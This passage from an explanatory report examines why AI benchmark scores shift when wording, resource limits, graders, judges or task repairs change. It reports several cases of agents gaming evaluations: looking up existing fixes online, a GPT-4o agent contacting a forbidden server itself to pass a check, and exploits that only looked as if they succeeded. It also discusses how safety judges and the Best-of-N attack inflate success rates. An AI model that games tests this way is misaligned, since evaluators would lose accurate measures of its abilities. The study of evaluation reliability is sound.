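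Scores also vary with the wording of the questions. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) reworded maths and general-knowledge questions without changing their answers and tested eight open models. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original GSM8K questions. It answered 38.2% of them correctly in every wording and 99.2% in at least one.

That 61-point range overstates how much scores would change if a maintainer rewrote a benchmark once. Each question had about 20 rewordings on average, and the lower figure counts a question only if the model answers all of them correctly. A model with an independent 95% chance on each of 20 wordings would get all of them right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), though its average score would still be 95%. For comparisons over time, it matters more that the strong models had more right answers that could become wrong than wrong answers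 that could become right. New wording could therefore narrow the measured gap between an old model and a better one. Thakur and colleagues tested small models on capability questions, and it is not known whether safety questions behave the same way.

### Memory, crashes and internet access

When agents write and run code, their scores depend on the machine they work on, as well as on what the model reads and how software interprets its reply. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* began with a mismatch between the company's scores on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of errors, most of them unrelated to the model.

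The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system shut down a task the moment it exceeded that amount, whereas the leaderboard's provider allowed short overruns. Both could truthfully have reported that they followed the recommended specifications.

Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, with the same harness and tasks, under six resource settings. These ranged from the strict ceiling to no ceiling at all. The total difference was 6 percentage points, and it arose in two stages:

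- Up to three times the recommended resources, crashes and similar errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the score did not change by more than chance. Most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway.
- Beyond that, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. The agent could now succeed with methods that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages or running memory-hungry tests.

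In the second stage, the test itself has become easier. One Terminal-Bench task involves fitting a statistical model, and some AI models start by installing a full set of data science tools. With little memory, the installation fails before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. Tight memory limits favour the models that write from scratch and generous limits help those that install the tools, so changing the limits can alter the gap between two models as well as their scores.

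The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, which tests agents on fixing bugs in existing software. Five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports a larger effect on Terminal-Bench 2, where scores rose by 5 to 10 points when the time limits were lifted along with the memory limits.

Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their settings. It recommends that benchmark designers set a guaranteed amount of memory and a separate, higher limit, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance. In *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, Marten credits Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's study, with devising the method for setting resources in that later version of the benchmark.

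Access to information can affect scores far more than memory does. The coding-tool company Cursor examined runs on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of software repair. It found that in 63% of its successes, Claude Opus 4.8 Max had looked up the existing fix instead of working it out. When Cursor hid the projects' later history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The gap between them grew from 12 points to 19, whereas the gap between GPT-4o and Claude on AgentDojo was smaller in the newer setup. Stricter or newer setups therefore don't seem to consistently bring models closer together.

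### From measured effects to published trends

These experiments show that settings can move a score by anywhere from a point or two to more than 20 points, and they show the direction of the change for a given model and test. They can't show how often this has distorted a published trend. The researchers chose which settings to vary, sometimes because they already suspected a problem, rather than sampling the changes that developers made between reports. A change in settings also distorts a trend only if it happens between two of the scores and nobody reruns the older model under the new settings. The evaluation group METR, for example, changed the harness it used to measure how long a task AI models can complete, but it also re-estimated the results for earlier models.

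Some recent reports disclose enough for readers to spot differences in test setup. On SWE-bench Pro, *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) ran four models, including its own, with the Claude Code harness and the rest with OpenHands. It also lists the memory, time and number of turns given to each task. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports memory limits of 4 GB for one version of SWE-bench, 12 GB for another and 16 GB for Terminal-Bench 2.0. Readers can use these details to see which scores came from matching setups, but not to work out what a model would have scored in a different one.

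To estimate how often settings have distorted trends, researchers would need a representative sample of published comparisons, the full settings on both dates, and reruns of the older models. Many papers don't even state when the evaluation took place. Gringras cites an earlier audit he carried out with Misha Salahshoor, which found that only 18.4% of 4,766 academic papers that tested language models gave the date.

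## What happens when the grader is replaced

Replacing the grader changes a model's score but not what the model does during the test, unlike a new harness or a longer time limit. Researchers can therefore measure the effect by grading the same saved outputs with each grader. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) did this with Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that rates the toxicity of a text between 0 and 1. Many researchers used Perspective to grade offensive output from language models, and Jigsaw retrained the model behind it from time to time without always telling them.

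### Old outputs with new toxicity scores

RealToxicityPrompts is a set of about 100,000 sentence openings for provoking models into toxic continuations. Its creators published Perspective's toxicity scores for the openings in 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same openings with Perspective in February 2023, the number scoring above 0.5, the usual threshold for "toxic", had dropped from 21,744 to 11,676. Their paper reports a 49% reduction, but the reduction calculated from these counts is 46%.

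HELM, a widely used benchmark that adds new models as they appear, used Perspective to grade the continuations of 37 models. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved continuations in April 2023, when HELM was about six months old. On HELM's main toxicity measure, the share of continuations above the threshold, 13 models got a different result and 24 positions in the ranking changed, since a model can also move when others overtake it. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd after its score fell by only 1.7 percentage points, from 10.7% to 9.0%.

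The pattern over time matters more than the ranks for a claim about progress. When the newer version of Perspective rescored the results in HELM, older toxicity scores mostly fell, while those of recently added models stayed the same. Anyone who plotted the published scores by date could have mistaken part of Perspective's growing leniency for progress by the models.

Perspective also affected the results less obviously, through the classification of openings as toxic or harmless. Researchers report toxicity separately for the two groups, and many kept the 2020 classification while scoring new continuations with the current version. As a result, models looked less toxic than they did when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored everything. The "toxic" group probably still contained thousands of openings that the current version scored below the threshold.

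Even very recent papers had this problem. UDDIA, a method for making models less toxic, had appeared only a few months earlier, yet its average worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6% on rescoring. The UDDIA paper had taken the scores for rival methods from an older paper. When all the methods were rescored, UDDIA looked worse relative to its rivals than it had in the original comparison.

Nobody will be able to repeat this exercise after December 31, 2026, when Perspective shuts down, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw will not offer direct help with moving to another service. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. They also archived its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can run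 a future grader on the same texts to see how it differs from Perspective, but the archive won't include Perspective's scores for the output of models released after the shutdown.

### Three ways a new judge can differ

Pozzobon and colleagues advise the maintainers of growing benchmarks to keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If its scores have changed, the maintainers should rescore every earlier model. That is safe advice, but some changes need less work than this, and others mean that the new grader is unusable. Zhang and Yang, in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, offer a way to tell them apart. They describe a judge with the formula

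s = g(w·z + b)

Here z is a list of the judge's assessments of one output, one for each criterion. The weights w set how much each criterion counts, b is an added constant, and g is an increasing function that turns the total into the score s. Replacing the judge can change any of these.

| Failure | What changes | Sign of it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved origin | The constant b | Scores shift together and keep their order | Convert old scores, using items that both judges have graded |
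| Changed order | The weights w | Some pairs of items swap places | Rescore the old outputs, or keep the old judge |
| Lost resolution | The function g becomes nearly flat | Most items get the same score | Do not use the new judge |

Converting old scores to a new scale can't make them comparable if the new judge ranks responses in a different order. Suppose one office assistant sends the attacker a small payment and warns the user, while another tries to send a large payment and fails. A judge that gives most weight to completed harm will score the small payment as worse, while one that gives most weight to intent will score the failed attempt as worse. If an older judge gave both the same score, no formula applied to that score can recover the difference.

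To see which failures occur in practice, Zhang and Yang had the old and new versions of three open judges score 348 research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions. They kept the prompt and settings fixed and registered their main tests in advance. Forty-eight proposals served as anchors, a small set for checking the judge that included 12 sound proposals and 12 with known flaws. The first two rows of the table are in standard deviations, and the average shift comes from proposals outside the anchor set.

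| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
| Gap between sound and flawed anchors | 1.88 to 3.17 | 1.00 to 3.92 | 0.73 to 0.24 |
| Share of the top 30% of proposals that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |
| Part of that beyond a repeat run of one version | 12 points | 35 points | 14 points |

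The change in Qwen mostly shifted the whole scale, with the new version more lenient on weak, middling and strong proposals alike. A conversion fitted on 40 or more proposals typically removed about three quarters of the average shift, but it explained less than 8% of the differences on individual proposals. Such a conversion might correct a published average, but it can't show which items the new judge would have scored differently.

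Gemma's average score barely changed, but its ranking changed the most. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. These shifts largely cancelled out, so an evaluator who checked only the average would have concluded that little had changed. This evidence suggests the new version is also the better judge, because it separates sound from flawed proposals much more clearly.

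The new version of Mistral scored proposals less finely than its predecessor, giving 93% of 300 proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each one. When Zhang and Yang asked it to list defects without giving a score, it distinguished sound from flawed proposals slightly better than its predecessor. Rewording the scoring prompt restored some of the spread in scores. The new version's scores didn't bunch together on a set of 48 code reviews, so a judge that works on one kind of material needs to be checked separately on another.

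These results contradict the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. Two comparisons of commercial models also went in opposite directions. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, but DeepSeek's "pro" model was more lenient than its "flash" model. Giving the old and new judges the same additional facts did little to close the gap between them, so the newer version's greater knowledge probably doesn't explain it.

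None of this material was about safety, so applying it to safety grading is an inference. The three failures could arise with any judge, but the shifts may differ in size, as the code reviews suggest. Still, a modest shift could matter a lot when a threshold turns harm scores into an attack success rate. If the scores followed a normal distribution and 40% of attacks counted as successful, a shift of 0.33 standard deviations towards leniency would lower the rate to 28%. A rate of 5% would fall to about 2.4%, making the agent seem about twice as safe.

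### Finding out whether the agent or the judge changed

Benchmark maintainers know when they replace a judge themselves, but the provider of a hosted judge may change it without notice. A worse score could then come from either the agent or the judge. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) developed a method for telling which one changed. The method is meant for companies that monitor a product continuously.

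In Li's method, people score a fixed set of items, called anchors, before monitoring begins. The main experiments used 200. During monitoring, the current judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor for every five new outputs from the product, and the software records the gap between the judge's score and the human one. The two scores don't have to match, because the test measures only change from the average gap at the start. The anchors and their human scores stay the same, so a lasting change in the gap must come from the judge.

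The next part is a running test that works like a series of bets that the gap has moved in a particular direction. An imaginary account starts with a balance of 1, and each new anchor score multiplies the balance by a number a little above or below 1. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the account ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Li's main dataset has five rating scales with two directions each, so it needs ten accounts. Raising an alarm when any account reaches 100 therefore keeps the total risk of a false alarm at or below 10%, however often someone checks the balances.

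A similar test monitors the product's own scores, and a simple rule combines the two results. If neither test raises an alarm, the rule reports no change. If the anchor test raises an alarm before the product test does, or within a set number of items afterwards, the rule attributes the change to the judge. If the product test raises an alarm and the anchor test does not within that number of items, the rule attributes the change to the product. When both the judge and the product have changed, the rule is designed to point to the judge, because a changed judge makes the evidence about the product unreliable. The team has to deal with the judge before it can find out whether the product also got worse.

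Li tested this by replacing one Gemini model with another as the judge partway through a stream of 1,200 assistant responses. The method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. A false alarm about the product was unlikely, though, because the new judge was more lenient and the product test detects only falling scores. On a second dataset, of text summaries, the method detected the same replacement in 50 of 60 runs.

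A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test of the method because it made an unchanged product appear to get worse. Half of the 120 runs changed only the judge, and half changed both the judge and the product. The rule attributed the change to the judge, as intended, in 110 of the 120 runs with a waiting period of 300 items and in 91 with a waiting period of 50. On the summaries, all 120 verdicts were right. There, the stricter prompt moved the scores further and the change showed up sooner in the anchors.

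The usual alternative is to run an ordinary significance test on recent scores every time a new one arrives. This raised a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed, because each repeated test adds another chance of error. Li's anchor test raised one in 3% of the same streams. But it needs enough anchors. With 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 outputs, it detected the Gemini replacement in only 4 of 60 runs. In another experiment with that smaller set, the rule mistakenly attributed the effect of a harsher judge to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

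A benchmark that tests a few models a year hardly needs the running test. Its maintainers could instead have the judge score all the anchors at each release and make one comparison. They should look at more than Li's average gap, though, because a change like Gemma's could leave the average almost unchanged. Zhang and Yang's check of about 200 judge calls tests first for bunched scores, then for changes in order and finally for a shift.

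### Judges of harmful output

Anchors show whether the judge has changed, but not whether an unchanged judge makes the same mistakes on a new model's outputs as on the old one's. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives reason to doubt that it does. The paper compares the verdicts of four specialised safety judges with more than 6,000 human labels, collected for responses to harmful requests. Many of these responses were produced under automated attack. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance.

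The researchers labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the many plain refusals that any judge could recognise, so the figure doesn't mean that safety judges are wrong half the time in ordinary use. Because of this selection, the labels provide a lot of evidence about false alarms but little about harm that judges miss. The study also excluded proprietary models, so it doesn't show how well the strongest current models would do as judges.

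For comparisons over time, variation in a judge's accuracy is more worrying than its average accuracy. On direct requests without an attack, one judge was right 45% of the time on responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of the time on responses from a larger Gemma model. A developer could therefore keep the same judge for two years and still measure the new model with a different error rate. Using the same grader removes drift from version changes, but not this problem. The only direct check is for people to label a fresh sample of each model's outputs.

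False alarms distort results more when an attack makes more attempts. An attack called Best-of-N tries many variations of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any response. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, an attacker with 100 independent harmless responses has a 63% chance of a recorded success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N seemed to be the strongest attack but was the weakest after a correction for false alarms. Reports that use different numbers of attempts therefore differ both in the strength of the attack and in how much the judge's mistakes can inflate the results.

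Changing the judge's prompt can change the results even when the judge model stays the same. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 prompts with one judge, Anthropic's Sonnet, on responses from six models. DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt. Across the six models, most of the variation came from differences in wording between prompts with the same structure. A report that names the judge but not its prompt therefore omits a choice that can nearly triple the measured rate.

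Deliberately editing a judge's prompt may have less effect than intended. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) gave judges altered definitions of safety and compared their verdicts with labels adjusted to match. Most judges largely failed to adapt to the new definition, and their accuracy dropped sharply. So an organisation that revises its safety policy can't rely on its old judge to apply the changes, and a new judge may assess harm differently even under the same written policy.

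### Reading the transcript or checking the end state

When a benchmark tests an agent, the evidence the grader sees matters as much as the choice of grader. A grader can read the transcript of the agent's messages and actions, or it can inspect the files, emails and accounts afterwards, as AgentDojo does. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) describes an agent that sends a presentation to a mailing list at the user's request. A grader that reads only the transcript finds no harm, because the message looks like routine internal email. But the list includes an address outside the company, which a grader can discover only by looking up the members.

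REDAgentBench, which Chen and colleagues released in August 2026, measures how much harm transcript grading can miss. It has 1,661 test cases involving email, banking, web browsing and files, and tests six models under three harnesses. Vaughan (2026) reports in the post *REDAgentBench* that grading by transcript found 7.7 to 11.7 percentage points less harm than checking the end state. By comparison, switching one Qwen model from the Hermes harness to Codex lowered its rate of harmful actions by 8.8 points. A developer that moved from end-state checks to transcript grading could therefore report an improvement of about the same size without changing the agent.

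The error can also go in the opposite direction if the judge counts attempts. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) uses both an end-state check and a judge, and the judge has separate labels for an agent that completed the harmful act, one that began or agreed to it, and one that never got far enough to face the choice. If an agent tries to delete a database and fails, the end-state check finds no damage, but the judge can still record the attempt. The two graders measure different things here, so a trend needs to use the same one throughout.

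End-state grading also depends on an environment whose state changes when the agent acts. MedAgentBench tests agents that work with simulated health records. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found that when an agent tries to write to one of these records, the software reports success but changes nothing, and the grader scores the message that the agent sent. Switching this benchmark to end-state grading would require rebuilding the environment.

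Showing a judge less of the transcript can make it miss errors while it still appears to catch them. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted single errors into correct runs of a simulated customer-support agent. Some errors left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and that reply appeared to catch between 34% and 76% of four such types of error. It couldn't have detected any of them, because it saw exactly the same text as in the correct runs, which it flagged just as often. When the judge saw every step and was instructed to check each one, it flagged all of these errors and none of the matching correct runs. The test used one mid-sized judge on an artificial task, but a detection rate alone can be misleading for any judge. Reports of a high detection rate for a safety judge should therefore include its false alarm rate on matching harmless runs.

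### Keeping an old judge or upgrading it

Keeping the old judge, often called "pinning" it, makes results easier to compare over time. A trend is easier to defend if every point on it comes from the same grader, and you can't predict from a version number whether the next judge will be stricter, more lenient or useless. The *Version Shift* results suggest that even a small update within one model family can disrupt an established scale.

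Pinning a judge to an old version also preserves its faults. Early versions of Perspective rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic, and slurs and coded language have changed since 2017, as Hartmann and colleagues explain. Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain it. The new versions of Qwen and Gemma separated sound from flawed proposals much better than the old ones. A safety score could also improve because agents have started to cause new kinds of harm that an old judge misses.

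Pinning the grader to one version may not be possible when another company hosts it. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that assist with everyday tasks, uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to decide whether an agent acted unsafely. If OpenAI withdraws that model, nobody will be able to add new agents to the results with the same grader. Google Cloud's general policy is to keep a withdrawn service running for a notice period before shutting it down, so users have time to compare the old grader with its replacement but can't keep the old one permanently. A dated version name doesn't fully solve this problem, because outsiders can't verify that the weights behind it haven't changed.

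*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives another practical reason to avoid commercial judges: sending them harmful material often led to account suspensions. Hartmann and colleagues recommend open-weight models with clear version numbers, and human labels where possible. A tester can store such a model and run it again years later, but it may be weaker than the best commercial judge and will fall further behind each year.

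When a better grader appears, it makes sense to use both the old and new ones for a while. Testers can grade the same outputs with both, have people label a sample from both the old and the new agents, and publish both sets of scores. If the new grader proves better, it should become the main one, and the old one can remain as a check on the trend for as long as it runs. This takes much less work than changing the tasks, which requires backfill or linking. Developers who change graders between their own reports could do the same.

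Testers can rescore old results only if they saved the material to be graded. Pozzobon and colleagues could rescore HELM because its maintainers had published the models' outputs, but they had to leave out studies that had not published theirs. For agents, testers need to keep the full transcript and a copy of the final state, including the mailing list's members, so that a better grader can be applied to them later.

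## Audited and repaired agent benchmarks

Testers can apply a better grader to saved transcripts of old runs, but this helps less when the task itself was faulty. If an agent received misleading instructions or too little memory, its run was not a fair attempt and is not worth regrading, so the maintainers have to change the task. A few teams have measured how much a benchmark's faults can change its scores by testing agents before and after such repairs.

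Most of these cases are capability tests, which matter for safety because developers use them to judge how dangerous a model could be. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), for instance, describes software engineering ability as a key component of the company's "Medium" risk level for models that act autonomously.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew up a checklist after reviewing 17 benchmarks that leading developers use or that had won awards. The checklist covers task validity, outcome validity and reporting. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the relevant skill. Outcome validity means that the grader records a success if and only if the agent has completed the task. The reporting items include whether the benchmark's developers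 disclose known flaws and estimate their effect.

When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity and all ten in reporting. On τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, 38% of the airline tasks are intentionally impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed. An agent passes these tasks if it leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing scores 38%, more than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

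The checklist also recommends freezing the whole environment at release and avoiding live websites. OSWorld, a test of computer use, had relied on live sites, and changes to them broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section without anyone editing the benchmark. Zhu and colleagues put the resulting drop in one leading open agent's score at 28 percentage points. That is the largest drop possible, since 13 is 28% of 46, and it would mean the agent had solved all 13 tasks on the original sites.

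### How the Terminal-Bench audit worked

Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks include compiling old software and training a small model. Terminal-Bench (2025) introduced version 2.0 that November as "better verified". People and language models had reviewed its 89 tasks, and testers had looked for ways to cheat on them. Within months, its issue trackers had more than 50 open defect reports from users.

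Buchanan and colleagues audited all 89 tasks with three AI agents working in sequence. The first gathered evidence on each task, including its files, records of earlier attempts and users' complaints. The second, an auditor, classified any defect using a rubric based on the checklist and proposed a repair. The third, a verifier, challenged that judgement and ran the task's reference solution, a known correct answer that should pass. The agents could only propose changes, and human maintainers decided which to accept.

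The stronger AI auditors mostly agreed with each other. Claude Code and Codex had a kappa of 0.80 on the type of defect, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But auditors can agree and still be wrong. The maintainers repaired 57% of the tasks that the workflow flagged, and the workflow flagged 71% of the tasks that they repaired. Both figures may overstate the workflow's accuracy, because it had helped to draw up the list of repairs.

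A check on another collection, Harbor-Index, was more independent. Human reviewers examined all 34 sampled tasks and confirmed 12 of the workflow's 14 flags, but found defects it had missed, including a wrong reference answer. The workflow seems good enough to help maintainers choose which tasks to inspect, but a task it passes may still be broken.

Together with earlier reports, the audit led to repairs in 28 tasks, which the maintainers released as version 2.1 in May 2026. Some of the 28 had more than one kind of defect:

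- In 16 tasks, the instructions and the tests disagreed, so a correct solution could fail.
- In 12 tasks, outside software or web content had drifted since release.
- In 8 tasks, the environment or its resource limits could stop a valid solution from running.

The Terminal-Bench (2026) release note counts nine tasks with outside changes instead of 12. The maintainers had stored a ready-built copy of the software for each task, much as the checklist advises, but this was not enough because the tasks could still reach the internet.

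### Nineteen agents before and after the repair

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents, each a pairing of a model with a harness, on both versions. Their abstract states that accuracy "increased by over 10 percentage points", which sounds like a typical gain but describes the largest ones. The straight line that best fits the 19 results is

score on 2.1 = 2.1 + 1.04 × score on 2.0

By this formula, an agent that scored 40% on the old version would score 43.7% on the new one, and an agent that scored 60% would score 64.5%. The usual gain was therefore about 4 or 5 points. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code had the largest gain, 12.1 points, which put its new score more than 7 points above what the formula predicts. That one result explains both the "over 10" in the abstract and the "up to 12" later in the paper.

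The pass rates for individual tasks show the same typical gain. The average pass rate rose by 13.5 points across the 28 repaired tasks, or 4.2 points when spread over all 89 tasks. The table groups the published changes by type of defect.

| Defect in the task | Tasks | Average change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tests disagreed, with or without other defects | 16 | +24.6 points |
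| Outside changes only | 8 | −4.6 points |
| Environment or resource limits only | 4 | +5.0 points |

Nearly all of the gain came from tasks whose instructions didn't match their tests, and five of those tasks accounted for most of it. On one, which requires a single file that works as both C and Python, the pass rate rose from 5% to 80% after the maintainers corrected the tests, which had been rejecting agents' correct solutions. These mismatches were mostly mistakes people made when writing the tasks, so the scores had been too low from the start.

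Repairing the tasks that had only drifted did not raise the average score, which fell slightly. Perhaps the outside changes had broken the reference solutions more often than they had stopped agents, which can look for another package when one disappears. The average fall comes largely from a single task, whose grader had accepted wrong answers because a broken build left it with nothing to compare them against. Most of the other falls are small enough to be due to chance.

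The order of the agents changed little between the versions. The Spearman rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order, and no agent moved more than three places. The formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the number of places an agent moved and n is the number of agents. With 19 agents and no ties, the squared moves add up to about 48, so a typical move was one or two places. The stable order is reassuring for a leaderboard, but someone who compared Opus 4.6 on version 2.0 with its successor on version 2.1 could mistake a 12-point increase from the benchmark's repairs for progress between the models.

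The two weakest agents, both below 40% on the old version, lost accuracy on the new one. Of the 28 repaired tasks, 19 were rated hard, so weak agents had little to gain when the tasks became solvable, but they could still lose points where the repaired tests stopped accepting wrong answers. Strong agents lost those points too, but they gained far more from hard tasks whose tests began accepting their correct solutions. The repair thus widened the measured gap between strong and weak agents. Using the fitted line to convert old scores would wrongly give the weakest agents a gain of about 3 points.

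### Longer time limits and the gap between harnesses

Even after the repairs, more than half of the failed attempts on version 2.1 ran out of time. The share ranged from 18% under Google's Gemini CLI harness to 68% under Claude Code, though each harness ran a different set of models. To test the effect of the time limit, Buchanan and colleagues gave some agents up to 32 times the standard limit.

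At the standard time limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex, OpenAI's own harness, than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's baseline. The longer limit closed most of that gap. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, it reduced the gap from 30 points to 5. The models could evidently do most of the same work with Terminus-2 but needed more time. A developer that switched from Terminus-2 to Codex between two reports could therefore announce a 20-point improvement without changing the model, though almost none of that improvement would appear at the longer limit.

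No single time limit is right for every purpose. A company that pays for an agent's time may care about the score at a short limit. An evaluator who wants to know the worst a model could do should probably allow much more time, since an attacker may be willing to wait. Whichever limit testers choose, they have to keep it. In September 2025, according to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), the maintainers asked the makers of the top agent, OB-1, to resubmit their scores with the correct limits. OB-1 came first again, so the wrong limits had not decided the ranking in that case.

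Time limits and task repairs can also interact. When Buchanan and colleagues increased the time allowed, the Chinese model GLM 5.1 solved eight more tasks on version 2.1 than on 2.0 and overtook GPT-5.4, whose total barely changed. Which model solved more tasks therefore depended on the benchmark version.

### CVE-Bench and the opposite correction

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tests agents' cyberattack ability by having them try to exploit known security holes in copies of real web applications. It has 40 tasks, according to SourcePulse's *cve-bench*. The team later applied the checklist to its own benchmark, and *CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang) describes the repairs. The old graders had mostly been too lenient.

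One of the attacks extracts data by timing. The attacker adds a SLEEP command to a database query so that the database pauses only if a guess about the data is right. The original grader only checked the database's log for the command, so an agent could pass by putting it in a part of the query that never ran. Version 2.0 requires the agent to extract data from a particular column. On the nine tasks affected, agents' success rates fell by up to 32.5 percentage points.

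Another attack tricks the application into contacting a forbidden server. The grader had checked only whether the server received a request, not who sent it. The team became suspicious when an agent built on GPT-4o kept succeeding at a difficult task of this kind, and found that the agent was contacting the server itself. Version 2.0 accepts requests only from the application. The change affected three tasks and lowered success rates by up to 10 points.

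Both figures must refer to the affected tasks alone, since nine tasks are only 22.5% of the benchmark's 40 and three are 7.5%. Over the whole benchmark, the two repairs together could lower a score by at most about 8 points (32.5 × 9/40 + 10 × 3/40). That is still a lot, because the best agent framework in the original paper succeeded on up to 13% of the vulnerabilities, according to Steel.dev's *Coding agent benchmark*.

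Version 2.0 also stopped counting failed logins as successes in two tasks, changed time limits and retry counts, and restricted three tasks that shared one application. Zhu and colleagues do not report separate effects of these changes. Steel.dev reports that version 2.1.0, from January 2026, changed the success criteria again, replacing arbitrary file uploads with running code on the target.

This correction is a bigger problem for safety claims than the one to Terminal-Bench. If a developer tested last year's model on the original version and this year's on version 2.0, the new model could look less capable of attacking websites even if its ability had grown. Repairing Terminal-Bench, by contrast, made most models look more capable. Both repairs drew on the same checklist, so readers can't infer from a team's use of it whether scores rose or fell.

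Government testers had noticed similar loopholes. CAISI, NIST's AI testing centre, runs a private version of CVE-Bench that mixes public tasks with its own. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a flaw that would send the server into an endless loop. Instead, it sent random data until the server stopped responding, which is a kind of attack but doesn't show that the model could exploit the flaw. CAISI plans to adopt the version 2.0 changes, after which comparing its new results with older ones will require the same care as comparing other testers' results.

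### SWE-bench and its successors

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can resolve real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects by changing the code. It checks each change with tests that the model doesn't see. Many of those tests rejected correct fixes, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers per problem, and kept 500. Developers soon adopted the resulting benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, as a standard measure of progress.

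OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a new review of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults. Some tests required a particular function name that was not in the bug report. Others checked for features that the bug report had not requested.

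The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. If no agent could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning drew on knowledge of the project's later release notes. In separate probes, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce original fixes or details of the problem statements. The faulty tasks thus made the benchmark too hard, except for models that had seen the answers, for which it was too easy.

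OpenAI looked only at tasks that a model often failed, so it was likely to miss tests that were too lenient, even though this was a good way to find tests that were too strict. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which lenient tests let agents pass 5.2% of the Verified tasks without a correct fix. Repairing only the tasks that OpenAI flagged would therefore have raised scores without removing these false passes.

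#### Agents that looked up the fix

An agent with internet access can also find the answer during the test. CAISI had allowed internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install software. In November 2025, after reviewing old transcripts, it reported that o3 had downloaded newer versions of the code and used the existing fix in two of 498 tasks. It found no cases where the other four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, had done this successfully. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5 had found published solutions three times and o3 once.

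At that rate, the effect on a score was under half a point, although CAISI warns that its search may have missed cases. Cursor's later study of SWE-bench Pro found that most of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successes came from looking up fixes. The two studies used different tests and methods, so they don't measure a trend, but they suggest that a loophole in an unchanged benchmark can stay harmless for years and then badly distort scores once agents learn to use it.

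Under the rules in Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity Update*, a run on version 2.0 scores zero if it finds its solution online, and every passing run needs a transcript. The first rule is a sensible way to close a loophole, but it also changed the scoring on a leaderboard that was already in use, and the benchmark's version number stayed the same.

#### A replacement with the same faults

When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an AI-assisted review found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and human engineers put the number at 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

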